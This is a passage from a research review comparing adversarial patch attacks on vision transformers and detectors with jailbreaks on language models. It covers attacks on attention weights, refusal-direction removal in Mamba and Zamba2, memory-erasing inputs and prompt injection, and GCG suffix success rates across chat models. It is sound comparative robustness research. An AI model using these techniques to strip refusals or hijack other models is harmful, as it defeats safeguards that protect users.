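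The content of one patch can therefore reach the other 195 in the first layer. In a convolutional network, each layer combines only neighbouring pixels, so a change in one corner needs many layers to spread across the image. The transformer's longer reach helps it relate distant parts of an image, but it also helps an attacker who controls a single patch.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto and colleagues tested an attacker who could overwrite one patch, about 0.5 per cent of the picture, and had full access to the model's weights and internal values. The patch could be conspicuous, and any wrong label counted as a success.

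### Why ordinary tests understated the weakness

In 2022, Lovisotto and colleagues argued that the usual tests of vision transformers missed part of their vulnerability to attacks. Several earlier papers had suggested that these models resist attacks better than convolutional networks. The usual tests follow the gradient, which measures how a model's error responds to a tiny change in each pixel. A changed pixel can alter a head's output through the value vectors or through the attention weights. In most of the layers the researchers examined, the typical effect through the weights was about a twentieth of the effect through the values, so an attack that followed the gradient treated the weights as almost fixed.

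Softmax produces this blind spot. Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.001. The gradient there predicts that raising the token's score by 1 would add only about 0.001 to the weight, so a gradient-based attack is unlikely to raise the score much. But because softmax exponentiates scores, raising this one by 10 would increase the weight to 0.96, whereas the gradient at the starting point predicts 0.011.

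The researchers therefore aimed their attack directly at the scores, before softmax. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that each model still labelled correctly. ViT and DeiT are families of vision transformers, and "T" and "B" mark small and large versions. "384" marks models that take larger images, where the patch covers only 0.17 per cent of the image. The improved attack adds momentum to the ordinary one, carrying part of each step's direction over to the next.

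| Model | No attack | Ordinary attack | Improved ordinary attack | Improved attack, also aimed at attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

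Ordinary tests understated the weakness, but much of that was because the attacks were poorly optimised. Adding momentum alone cut DeiT-B's accuracy from 36.0 to 16.8 per cent, while targeting attention without momentum cut it only to 33.7 per cent. For ViT-B, either change alone cut accuracy to about 3 per cent.

The two large models also differ in robustness far more than an architectural explanation would suggest. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture but different training, and the strongest attack left them with 0.1 and 13.1 per cent accuracy. The gap was wider on larger pictures, where accuracy was 1.9 and 40.6 per cent. The size of the query and key matrices does not explain this difference, although the researchers identified large matrices as one condition for an easy attack. They measured the most that the combined matrices can stretch a vector. In the first layer, this rose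 from 0.8 before training to 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, the more robust model.

ResNet-50 did better than every transformer in the table, but the comparison depends on where the patch is. Moving it from the top left corner, the position used in the table, to the centre cut ResNet-50's accuracy under the improved attack from 49.0 to 31.1 per cent, while DeiT-B's accuracy under the attention attack stayed at about 12 per cent. ResNet-50 also differs from the transformers in size and training, and it was not tested against an attack designed for convolutional networks.

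Attention mattered more in object detection. Mean average precision (mAP) scores detectors from 0 to 100 on how accurately they find, name and draw boxes around objects. DETR, an early detection transformer, passes an image through a convolutional network, called the backbone, and then through attention layers. In the version with a 101-layer backbone, an ordinary patch attack reduced mAP from 54.4 to 31.8. Targeting attention as well reduced it to 2.1, as did targeting only the first layer's attention and ignoring the detector's output. The researchers excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch from the score, so the patch was suppressing detections elsewhere in the image.

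With a 50-layer backbone, the combined attack left an mAP of 21.0, ten times as high, although the attention formula was the same. Lovisotto and colleagues suspected that large values from the backbone make the first attention layer especially brittle. If so, the weakness depends on the inputs to attention as well as on attention itself. They acknowledged that other attention mechanisms are probably less affected.

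### When each query consults only a few positions

Deformable attention is one of those mechanisms. Each query predicts a few places in the image to read from, often four, and a weight for each of them:

output for query q = Σₖ A_qk × x(p_q + Δp_qk)

Here p_q is a reference point in the image, Δp_qk is the offset to the k-th place the query reads, x is the content there, and the weights A_qk sum to one. The model computes the offsets and weights from the query alone, without comparing queries with keys.

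*Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) found that attacks like the 2022 one did little damage to Deformable DETR, even with larger patches. Many queries never attend to the attacker's patch, and the locations a query attends to change with its content. The researchers then attacked the offsets that set these locations, so that queries across the image attended to locations the attacker chose. Average precision fell to zero, and they report the same result for a system that combines seven cameras, after changing about 0.1 per cent of the total view.

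Attackers can misdirect attention even when it doesn't use dot-product scoring. In deformable attention, the image still determines which locations the model attends to, so changing the image can change those locations.

The study provides less evidence about how much the misdirection contributed. Attacks that only redirected attention needed larger patches than attacks that also targeted the detector's errors. None of the attacks compared targeted only those errors, so it is unclear how well that would have worked without redirecting attention. The researchers also tested on only 40 frames from each dataset.

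### Does the 2026 detector study have the right control?

In an August 2026 study, Jayasundara and colleagues attacked detectors without a visible patch, changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Their attack pushed the attention of positions inside detected objects towards one of four wrong patterns, without regard to the detector's output. They place the weakness "in the attention structure itself". DINO, the second detector in the table, uses deformable attention.

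| Condition | mAP, DETR with ResNet-50 | mAP, DINO with Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise of the same size | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Equal attention to all positions | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Scores in reverse order | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak moved to the least-attended position | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Scores shuffled | 2.58 | 9.22 |

The most damaging pattern for DETR was equal attention, the opposite of a sink. A cap on attention scores would not prevent it, because scores can be equal under any cap. The term "attention attack" therefore covers at least two failures: too much attention to one position, and too little distinction between positions.

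The study's only control is random noise. Small random changes rarely do much harm to any kind of neural network, while optimised changes of the same size often do. The control shows that the direction of the change matters, but not that attention makes the detector vulnerable. To test that, the researchers would have needed to attack a detector without attention, or target a different kind of layer in the same detector.

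The attack sharply reduced the scores of all eight detectors tested, but all eight use attention, so the results can't show whether attention makes detectors more vulnerable than convolution does. These results would be the same even if convolutional detectors collapsed just as easily under attacks built for them. Agreement across the four patterns has a similar limit, since all four disrupted attention.

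Even within one detector, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The attack targets only the attention scores, but it does so by changing pixels, and those changes pass through the backbone first, so they can alter the value vectors too. Activation patching could separate the two effects by running the detector on the attacked image with the clean image's attention weights. If detection recovered, the corrupted weights would be responsible for the failure.

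An attack on a detector's output offers a partial comparison. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues attacked 12 detection transformers through their predicted boxes and labels in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025). The "attention" in the title refers to a map of sensitive pixels that the attack learns, not to the attention inside the model. Their general attack reduced DETR's mAP to 4.1, and a variant designed to make objects vanish was more effective than the general attack against several DINO models. Jayasundara and colleagues used the same experimental set-up but compared their results only with the general attack.

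| DINO backbone | General attack on output | Vanishing attack on output | Attack on attention (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| Swin-L | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |

On these three models, the vanishing attack did more damage than the attention attack that spreads weight equally. However, reversing the scores was the most effective attack on Swin-L, reducing its mAP to 1.44, and attacking attention was clearly more effective on DETR. Attention is an efficient target in some detectors, but an attacker can cause a similar collapse in accuracy without targeting it. Yahn and colleagues also report that their method works on three families of convolutional detector, which suggests a weakness that extends beyond attention.

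Transformer-based object detectors can look safer than they are when tested with attacks developed on other models. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) found that modern attacks transfer poorly to these detectors, including DINO.

The backbone is another plausible source of the weakness. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) concludes that backbones affect robustness more than the parts specific to detection. Three detectors, one of them a DETR-style transformer, became more accurate on both clean and attacked images when their backbones were enlarged and their detection parts were shrunk to keep the speed the same. Because both parts changed at once, the redesign alone can't show which change helped, but it gives a reason to test the backbone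 before blaming attention. Jayasundara and colleagues leave the fundamental reasons for the vulnerability to future work.

### What matching the training changed

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies compared transformers with convolutional networks that differed in size and training. Some compared a convolutional network with 25 million parameters to a transformer with 86 million. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. After 100 passes through the same training images, ResNet-50 labelled 76.9 per cent of ordinary test images correctly and DeiT-S labelled 76.8 per cent correctly.

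Without special protection, both models scored zero against a standard attack that changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. The researchers then used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. The transformer did better at first. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, a function with a sharp corner at zero, and replacing it with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, closed the gap.

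For patch attacks, the important difference between the two models was data augmentation, which alters the training images to make them more varied. DeiT-S was trained with three such methods, while the usual ResNet-50 was trained with none. One of the three, CutMix, pastes part of one image into another, so the model trains on images that contain foreign patches.

| Test | ResNet-50, usual version | ResNet-50, after matching | DeiT-S |
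|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to all pixels, after adversarial training | 26.4% | 35.5% (GELU) | 35.5% |
| Four texture patches | 19.7% | 48.6% (same three augmentations) | 47.7% |
| Difficult natural photographs | 3.2% | 6.3% (best recipe found) | 12.2% |

The percentages are the share of images that each model labelled correctly. ResNet-50 reached 52.4 per cent on the patch test, but only with the best of eight combinations of augmentations, so the 48.6 per cent in the table is the fairer comparison.

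The matched training setups were not identical. The transformer's optimiser made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, and its strong augmentations made that training unstable. Training the transformer with a convolutional-style recipe lowered its accuracy under one attack by 8.4 percentage points. Using the same recipe for both architectures is therefore not necessarily fair, since a recipe that suits one can handicap the other.

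The last row of the table shows that this method can detect an effect of architecture. On difficult natural photographs, the transformer kept a clear lead after every change Bai and colleagues made to the training recipe. But its lead under attack disappeared, which is good evidence that that lead came from training and not from attention.

But their study can't rule out a weakness that only an attack on attention would reveal, because their patch attack, which altered up to 10 per cent of the image, did not target attention. Lovisotto and colleagues did target attention, but they did not match the models' training. Neither study combines matched training with attacks designed for each architecture.

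### What carries over to language models

The most useful lesson for language models is that gradient-based attacks can miss a weakness in the attention weights, which is another reason to test defences with adaptive attacks. The suffix method GCG also uses gradients, but its suffixes still dominate the formatting tokens, so this problem may be less serious in text.

These numbers don't carry over to language models, partly because the inputs differ. An attacker who controls one 16-by-16 colour patch can adjust 768 numbers almost freely, whereas a text token has to be chosen from a fixed vocabulary. The patch replaces part of the image, so the number of tokens stays the same, while a suffix adds tokens and so dilutes attention to the others. The patch can also alter the internal vectors of every other patch, but a suffix can't change those of the request before it.

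The attackers' access differs too. In the 2022 study, the deformable attention study and the 2026 detector study, the attacker had the model's weights. Someone attacking a commercial chat model usually has only its replies, though suffixes made on an open model sometimes work on commercial models.

Attacks on image models differ from jailbreaks most in their goal. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and an attack on a detector can succeed by making objects disappear. A jailbreak must leave the model able to understand the request and write a coherent answer. Spreading attention equally over all positions ruins a detector, but it would probably make a language model produce gibberish. Lovisotto and colleagues found that targeting attention improved their attacks less consistently when the model had to give one particular wrong label than when any error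 counted. The evidence that misdirecting attention can break an image model is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can make a model produce a chosen answer.

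## Are models without attention safer?

Removing attention does not protect a language model from jailbreaks. Hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 81.5 to 98 per cent of the time against a state-space model, which has no attention, and a single direction in its internal vectors controls its refusals much as one does in a transformer. Attacks can still work in ways specific to an architecture, because a state-space model stores earlier text differently and can lose it in a way that a transformer can't.

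### How a state-space model remembers

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, and each new position compares its query with all those keys. A state-space model has no such record. It carries a fixed-size set of numbers, called the state, and updates it once per token:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the current token's vector and h_(t−1) is the state before that token. A_t determines how much of the previous state is kept, and B_t determines how the current token enters the new state. The output at each position is C_t h_t, so earlier text can affect the output only through the state.

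In Mamba, how much the model forgets depends partly on the current token. The model computes a step size Δ_t from that token and sets A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is fixed after training. If A is −1 for some number in the state, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of the old value and a step size of 0.69 keeps half.

If six tokens in a row each keep half of the old value, 0.5⁶ of it remains, or about 1.6 per cent. With a step size of 0.01 for all six tokens, 94 per cent would remain. A short stretch of text can therefore erase most of the old value if its tokens produce large step sizes.

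That layer cannot undo the loss, which accumulates from token to token. Its state holds only the faded copy of the value, mixed with newer content, so scaling the 1.6 per cent back up would scale up the newer content too. In a transformer, added tokens shrink the attention weights of the old ones but leave the old keys and values unchanged. The weights are computed afresh at every position, so a later position, or another head, can still retrieve an old token in full if its query matches that token's key well enough.

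A transformer can therefore still attend to the unchanged request while it writes the reply after a suffix, but a state-space model can use only what remains in its state.

### Jailbreaks against a model with no attention

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state-space model with 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. The model answered only 10.5 per cent of plain harmful requests. The researchers then tried three published families of jailbreak on 200 harmful requests each. The most effective family succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time, one based on fiction 87.0 per cent, and one based on roleplay 81.5 per cent.

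The exact figures depend on the judge, Meta's Llama Guard classifier. For the most effective family, Llama Guard counted 98.0 per cent as successes, while a Google classifier counted 78.0 per cent. Two people also labelled a sample of replies without seeing Llama Guard's scores. Llama Guard matched their shared verdict 94.8 per cent of the time, and all its errors were safe replies counted as successful attacks. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower, but they are still high.

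These results show that jailbreaks don't require attention. But the same attacks had very different success rates on the three transformers in the study, which suggests that vulnerability depends on more than architecture. The results therefore don't establish that state-space models are as vulnerable as transformers.

### Carrying a refusal direction from Llama to Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether the two architectures represent refusal in the same way. They ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba, recorded their internal vectors, and computed the rotation that best matched Llama's vectors to Falcon-Mamba's. They applied this rotation to Llama's refusal direction and removed the resulting direction from Falcon-Mamba's vectors while it processed plain harmful requests. As a control, they applied the rotation to a random direction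 and subtracted any part of the result that lay along Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. It includes two more models. RWKV-6 is a recurrent network that carries a state forward, as Mamba does, but updates it differently. Zamba2 is a hybrid that combines Mamba components with a few attention layers.

| Model and place of the change | Source of the direction | No change | Carried-over direction removed | Random direction removed |
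|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba components | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing the carried-over direction worked about as well as removing Falcon-Mamba's own, which raised the figure to 41.5 per cent. The replies remained coherent, so the model had not simply broken down.

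The researchers chose a rotation because it preserves all lengths and angles, whereas a more flexible map could build Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction out of unrelated ones. This restriction protects less than it seems to, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions can turn any one direction into any other. The researchers fitted the rotation to matching harmful and harmless prompts, so it may have lined up the two refusal directions just because both models tell those prompts apart.

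When prompts were deliberately mismatched between the two models, a harm detector carried over from one to the other fell from near-perfect to below chance. But pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones would ruin the alignment even if the models shared nothing beyond a distinction between the two kinds of prompt. The result is better evidence that both models have a refusal direction than that their internal geometry matches in detail. A refusal direction in both models is enough to address whether refusal needs attention, and the effect of removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction supports this finding without relying on a rotation between the models.

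Evidence for the reverse transfer, from state-space model to transformer, comes mainly from the more flexible map. With that map, a direction from Falcon-Mamba raised Llama's figure from 2.5 to 79.0 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent for a random direction. With the rotation, Mistral's figure was 92.5 per cent, but only 3 per cent of those replies were coherent, so the researchers did not count that result.

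### Weaker results on RWKV-6 and Zamba2

The effect on RWKV-6 is less specific. Removing a random direction made it answer almost a third of harmful requests, so part of the rise to 54.7 per cent probably comes from disturbing the model in general. The gap between the two rates is still too large to be due to chance.

The results also depend on the judge. A check for refusal phrases near the start of each reply gave 28.3 per cent for the carried-over direction and 0.7 per cent for the random one. RWKV-6 often began with an apology and then complied or repeated itself, and the check counted those replies as refusals. Llama Guard assessed the whole reply and gave higher figures for both directions, so the effect looked larger in absolute terms but less specific to the carried-over direction.

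In Zamba2, removing the direction from the Mamba components had the largest effect in the table. Removing it from the attention layers raised the figure only from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent, and the margins of error for the carried-over and random directions overlap. Strong interventions on the Mamba components could make replies incoherent, so the researchers lowered the strength until at least 80 per cent were coherent. At a lower strength, every reply was coherent, and the model answered 60 per cent of requests with the carried-over direction removed and 5 per cent with the random one removed.

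Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the Mamba components matter more for refusal because there are more of them. Attention appears in only 13 of Zamba2's 81 layers, and those layers share two sets of weights. They did not test this explanation, and the finding comes from one model. But the finding shows that refusal in a model with attention can depend mostly on its other components.

### Optimised suffixes on the state-space model

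Results on adversarial suffixes are a better comparison with the attention studies than results on hand-written jailbreaks, because those studies traced the suffixes' success to the attention they attract. Suffixes still worked to some extent on Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention mechanism.

| Type of suffix | Success on undefended Falcon-Mamba |
|---|---|
| Optimised without gradients | 97.5% |
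| Optimised with gradients | 22.0% |
| Optimised against the researchers' defence | 15.0% |

The last suffixes had to get past a defence as well as cause a jailbreak, which may explain why they did worse when the defence was absent. The defence uses the refusal direction and does no better than a much simpler rule.

The difference between the first two rows is harder to explain. Gradients give a search more information, so a gradient-based search should usually find stronger suffixes. The paper is also inconsistent about this test. Its main text gives the result for Falcon-Mamba, but according to an appendix, the researchers did not adapt the gradient search to that model. The judge may also have counted too many successes, since it rated 41 per cent of suffix attacks on Mistral as successful, while a second judge rated 16 per cent as successful.

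The 22 per cent figure falls within the range that the gradient method reached on the three transformers, so it does not suggest that state-space models resist suffixes, particularly since researchers developed and refined the method on transformers. The results show that a suffix can succeed by attracting attention but does not have to. They do not show how the suffixes work inside Falcon-Mamba. The suffixes might suppress the refusal direction, weaken the stored request, or do something else.

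### Short inputs that erase a model's memory

State-space models have their own weakness. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that certain short inputs can make Mamba lose information from earlier in the text. The paper derives the mechanism from Mamba's update rule. If every token in such an input keeps at most a fixed fraction of the old state, the old content shrinks exponentially with the input's length while the new content stays large.

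To measure the effect, they gave models the abstract of a scientific paper, then one of seven short inputs, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first one. They scored the answers so that guessing earns 0 and perfect accuracy earns 1:

score = (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5, with negative results set to 0

The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer. They have the same number of parameters, context length and training data, and neither has been fine-tuned. The researchers also tested SmolLM3-3B, a transformer trained to follow instructions, and Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which seven of every eight blocks are Mamba blocks.

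| Model | Type | No added input | Average over seven inputs | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba's accuracy fell from about 62 to 55 per cent, and five of the seven inputs caused a statistically significant drop across the test conditions. Mamba still answered "true" or "false" as asked, so the drop was not due to wrongly formatted answers.

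Pythia's result can't show that a transformer would have kept the information. Pythia scored 0.033 before any attack, which means it answered about 52 per cent of questions correctly, little better than chance. It could lose at most 0.033, while Mamba lost 0.151 on average. A small rise from such a low score isn't evidence of resistance either.

Le Mercier and colleagues recognised the floor problem in their matched comparison and added SmolLM3, which started with a perfect score and kept nearly all of it. This shows that a capable transformer can withstand these inputs. But SmolLM3 is not a matched comparison for Mamba-2.8b, because only SmolLM3 has been trained to follow instructions, and that training may itself help a model ignore distracting text.

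The researchers say they know of no open instruction-tuned Mamba of comparable size. The Falcon-Mamba model in the refusal study is instruction-tuned but has 7 billion parameters. Testing it against an instruction-tuned transformer of that size would avoid both problems.

Jamba's resistance also has two possible explanations. Its attention layers may retrieve what its Mamba blocks have lost, as the researchers expected, or its instruction tuning may protect it. When the prompt included a reminder to focus on the first abstract, one input reduced the score of another hybrid, Nemotron-3-Nano, from 0.892 to 0.683, but each of the other six raised it.

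### Does overwriting the state explain the failure?

Overwriting the state does not seem to explain all of the damage. Le Mercier and colleagues optimised inputs to overwrite the state in Mamba's first layer as completely as possible. These inputs left the state pointing in almost the same direction as if the model had never read the earlier text, yet most of them did less damage than the original seven.

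One reason may be that every layer has its own state, so wiping the first leaves the others partly intact. The damage was much more closely related to the size of the internal vectors in the middle layers (a correlation of −0.97 at one layer). An input that the researchers optimised to enlarge those vectors did more damage than six of the seven original inputs. But such an input may also change much else in the model, and they acknowledge that they did not isolate the cause. The update rule shows that a state-space model can lose its memory in this way, but it's less certain that this is the main reason Mamba fails.

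Another optimised input reduced the scores of Mamba, Pythia and Jamba to zero. The paper's abstract contrasts Jamba's collapse with the resistance of pure transformers, but Pythia is a pure transformer and it collapsed too, although its score was already low. Three instruction-tuned transformers with between 3 and 70 billion parameters resisted the input. The researchers treat this case as a failure that isn't specific to state-space models.

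Their evidence for a weakness in Jamba comes instead from prompt injection, in which text inside a document makes a model carry out someone else's task. They scored the attack's success from 0 to 1, first with the injected task alone and then with added text resembling the memory-erasing inputs. The last column shows the effect of one component of that text.

| Model | Injected task alone | With all the added text | With one component |
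|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini (hybrid) | 0.490 | 0.743 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 0.403 | 0.510 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (transformer) | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.398 |

The full text helped the attack most on Jamba, as we would expect if its Mamba blocks were a weakness. But it had opposite effects on the two Llama models, which are both transformers, so size or training must also matter. The single component raised success by about 46 per cent in both Jamba and the larger Llama and slightly lowered it in the smaller one, so its effect didn't divide by architecture.

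Memory loss is also different from a jailbreak. The questions tested whether a model could still use earlier information, not whether it would refuse a harmful request. Le Mercier and colleagues warn that a model could forget earlier safety rules in the same way, but they did not test this. An attacker would need the model to forget the rules but retain the harmful request, so erasing everything would not work.

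### Shared representations as a rival explanation

Every transformer has attention, but if jailbreaks can work without it, attention may not be why they work on so many transformers. A rival explanation is that the models share representations, which is how Angell and colleagues explain jailbreak transfer. Across 20 open models and 33 attacks, they found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer between two models if it was strong on the first and if the models' internal vectors were similar on harmless prompts.

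In their distillation experiment, the researchers trained a student model on a teacher model's harmless answers. This could have weakened the student's refusals, so they also included harmful requests paired with the student's own refusals. In one case, with a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42, a large increase given that few pairs of models in the study scored above 0.5.

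After the training, jailbreaks that worked on the student succeeded more often against the teacher in all three pairs of models. The training had not changed the teacher, so the increase means that the student had become a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses.

This explanation also accounts for why jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transferred far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. Models trained on similar text probably represent a persona in similar ways, but they may differ more in how they handle an unusual code. Attention alone doesn't predict this difference, since the models process both kinds of attack with attention.

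*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) extracted a direction from models' internal representations of one class of jailbreak and used it to make quite different classes less effective. Successful jailbreaks also weakened the models' internal signal that a request was harmful. Different attacks may therefore have the same effect on a model's representation of harm, however they produce it.

An attack may fail to transfer even between models with similar representations if each model encodes the input differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* tries to explain why text jailbreaks transfer between language models but image jailbreaks generally fail to transfer between models that process both images and text. It proposes that text reaches every model through much the same set of tokens, while each model translates images into internal vectors in its own way. On this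 account, an attack that depends on one model's translation has little effect on another. Models that process both images and text usually have attention too, so sharing attention does not guarantee transfer.

All 20 models in Angell and colleagues' study are transformers, so it doesn't show whether the pattern extends to models without attention. Bosco and Srinivasan's results suggest it might, because harm and refusal have usable directions in both architectures and the same hand-written attacks can work on both. But Bosco and Srinivasan did not measure how similar the models are overall or test whether that similarity predicts transfer.

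Combining the two designs would help separate the explanations. Researchers could choose pairs of models with equal similarity, some pairing two transformers and others pairing a transformer with a state-space model. If jailbreaks transferred equally often in both groups, shared representations would explain transfer without involving attention. If they transferred much less often between architectures, similarity in how models process text would matter too.

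Redirected attention may explain how a piece of text affects the refusal signal inside a particular transformer, even if shared representations explain why the same text defeats several models.

### Where the architecture makes a difference

The closest counterpart to an attention weight in Mamba is the step size, which helps control how strongly each token affects the state and how much old content the state keeps. Bosco and Srinivasan could tell from Falcon-Mamba's step sizes whether a prompt was harmful, even when harmful and harmless prompts had similar wording. But when they replaced the step sizes with a constant, the model still refused 95.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 91.7 per cent before. The test covered only 24 replies and no jailbreaks. It suggests that ordinary refusals don't depend on the step size changing from token to token, but an attack might still exploit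 those changes.

The same jailbreak may also affect architectures differently. The researchers measured the direction in which roleplay attacks shift a model's internal vectors and compared it with the refusal direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The result was −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba and −0.49 in RWKV-6, but 0.65 in Llama and 0.74 in Mistral.

Much of this contrast comes from measuring the architectures at different points. The transformer figures come from the residual stream, which sums the outputs of many layers, while the other figures come from single components before that sum. In the output of the transformers' attention layers, the values were close to zero, at 0.08 for Llama and −0.11 for Mistral. The architectures still differ, but by much less than the first figures suggest.

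Replacing attention with a recurrent state would prevent attacks that depend on capturing attention, including those that use attention sinks. It would also remove the model's ability to look back at a safety rule or request that the state has lost. Hybrids keep some of that ability, but they contain both mechanisms, and in Zamba2 the Mamba components had most of the control over refusal.

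## How much depends on how the model was trained?

A transformer's vulnerability to jailbreaks depends heavily on its training. Suffix attacks succeed far more often on some softmax transformers than on others, and a few minutes of further training has cut their success rate on the same model by 40% to 90%. But none of the training methods in these studies stopped every attack, and some of the methods that reduced attack success the most also made the models much less useful.

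### How far transformers differ

*Beyond Suffixes* ran the GCG suffix attack separately on five open chat models of about 7 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 to judge the replies. The success rate ranged from 11 per cent on DeepSeek-7B to 94 per cent on Mistral-7B. Bosco and Srinivasan gave the attack the same budget on three transformers, and it succeeded 41.0 per cent of the time on Mistral-7B, 6.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and never on Llama-3.1-8B. *Attention Is Where You Attack* tested an attack that targets attention directly, and its success rate ranged from 1 per cent on Gemma-2-9B to 36 per cent on Mistral-7B.

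These rates vary too much for softmax attention to make all transformers equally easy to jailbreak. The spread doesn't refute the weaker claim that every capable transformer has some suffix that defeats it, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no better one exists. It also doesn't show that training causes the differences, since the models also differ in pre-training data, tokenisers, the details of their attention layers and, in some cases, size.

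The measured rates also vary widely between studies of the same model. The table also includes the undefended models from two papers on defences, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) and *AlphaSteer* (2025). All four studies used GCG.

| Model | *Beyond Suffixes* | Fu and Wang | Bosco and Srinivasan | *AlphaSteer* |
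|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 74.6% | 41.0% | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 84.6% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 71.2% | 6.7% | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 41.0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-7B | 11% | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 11.2% | 0.0% | 42.5% |

Some of this variation may come from differences between versions. Bosco and Srinivasan attacked an earlier release of Mistral-7B than the other two studies did, and Fu and Wang list Llama-3-8B among their models but report results for Llama-3.1-8B. The length of the search doesn't explain the difference in results for Llama-3.1-8B, since the attack that succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time ran for 200 steps and the one that never succeeded ran for 500. The choice of requests, judges and other settings probably matters more.

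The ranking of the models is more consistent across studies than the rates are. Mistral was more vulnerable than Qwen in all three studies that tested both, and Qwen was more vulnerable than Llama-3.1 in both studies that compared them.

### Resistant models and weak attacks

A low success rate may mean only that the search for a suffix went badly, which is probably true of DeepSeek's 11 per cent. In *Beyond Suffixes*, suffixes optimised on Qwen succeeded on 19 of 100 requests to DeepSeek, and suffixes optimised on Llama-2 succeeded on 20. The search on DeepSeek could use that model's own gradients, so it should have found suffixes at least as good as these. It didn't, so the 11 per cent understates how vulnerable DeepSeek is.

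Resisting suffixes also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist other attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fu and Wang's suffixes succeeded 11.2 per cent of the time, while an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request succeeded 41.8 per cent.

Hand-written jailbreaks avoid the problem of a failed search because the wording is the same for every model. Bosco and Srinivasan also tested two transformers with the three families of jailbreaks they had used on Falcon-Mamba.

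| Family of jailbreak | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective on Falcon-Mamba | 96.0% | 28.0% |
| Fiction | 96.5% | 19.5% |
| Roleplay | 63.5% | 0.5% |

The suffix search therefore isn't the only cause of the gap between the models. Bosco and Srinivasan describe Llama-3.1-8B as more heavily safety-tuned, which would explain the gap, but they didn't vary the safety training to test this.

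### Two chat models from one base

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat offer a better comparison, because both were fine-tuned from Meta's Llama-2-7B and so share an architecture, size, tokeniser and pre-training data. Meta gave its chat version extensive safety training, while Vicuna's developers trained theirs on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

Suffixes optimised on the model they attacked succeeded about twice as often on Vicuna as on the other model. The rates were 91 per cent against 40 in *Beyond Suffixes* and 84.6 per cent against 41.0 in Fu and Wang's tests. Borrowed suffixes separated the two models completely. The table counts a request as a success if the borrowed text worked when placed either before or after it.

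| Model on which the suffixes were optimised | Success on Vicuna-7B | Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 61% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 0% |

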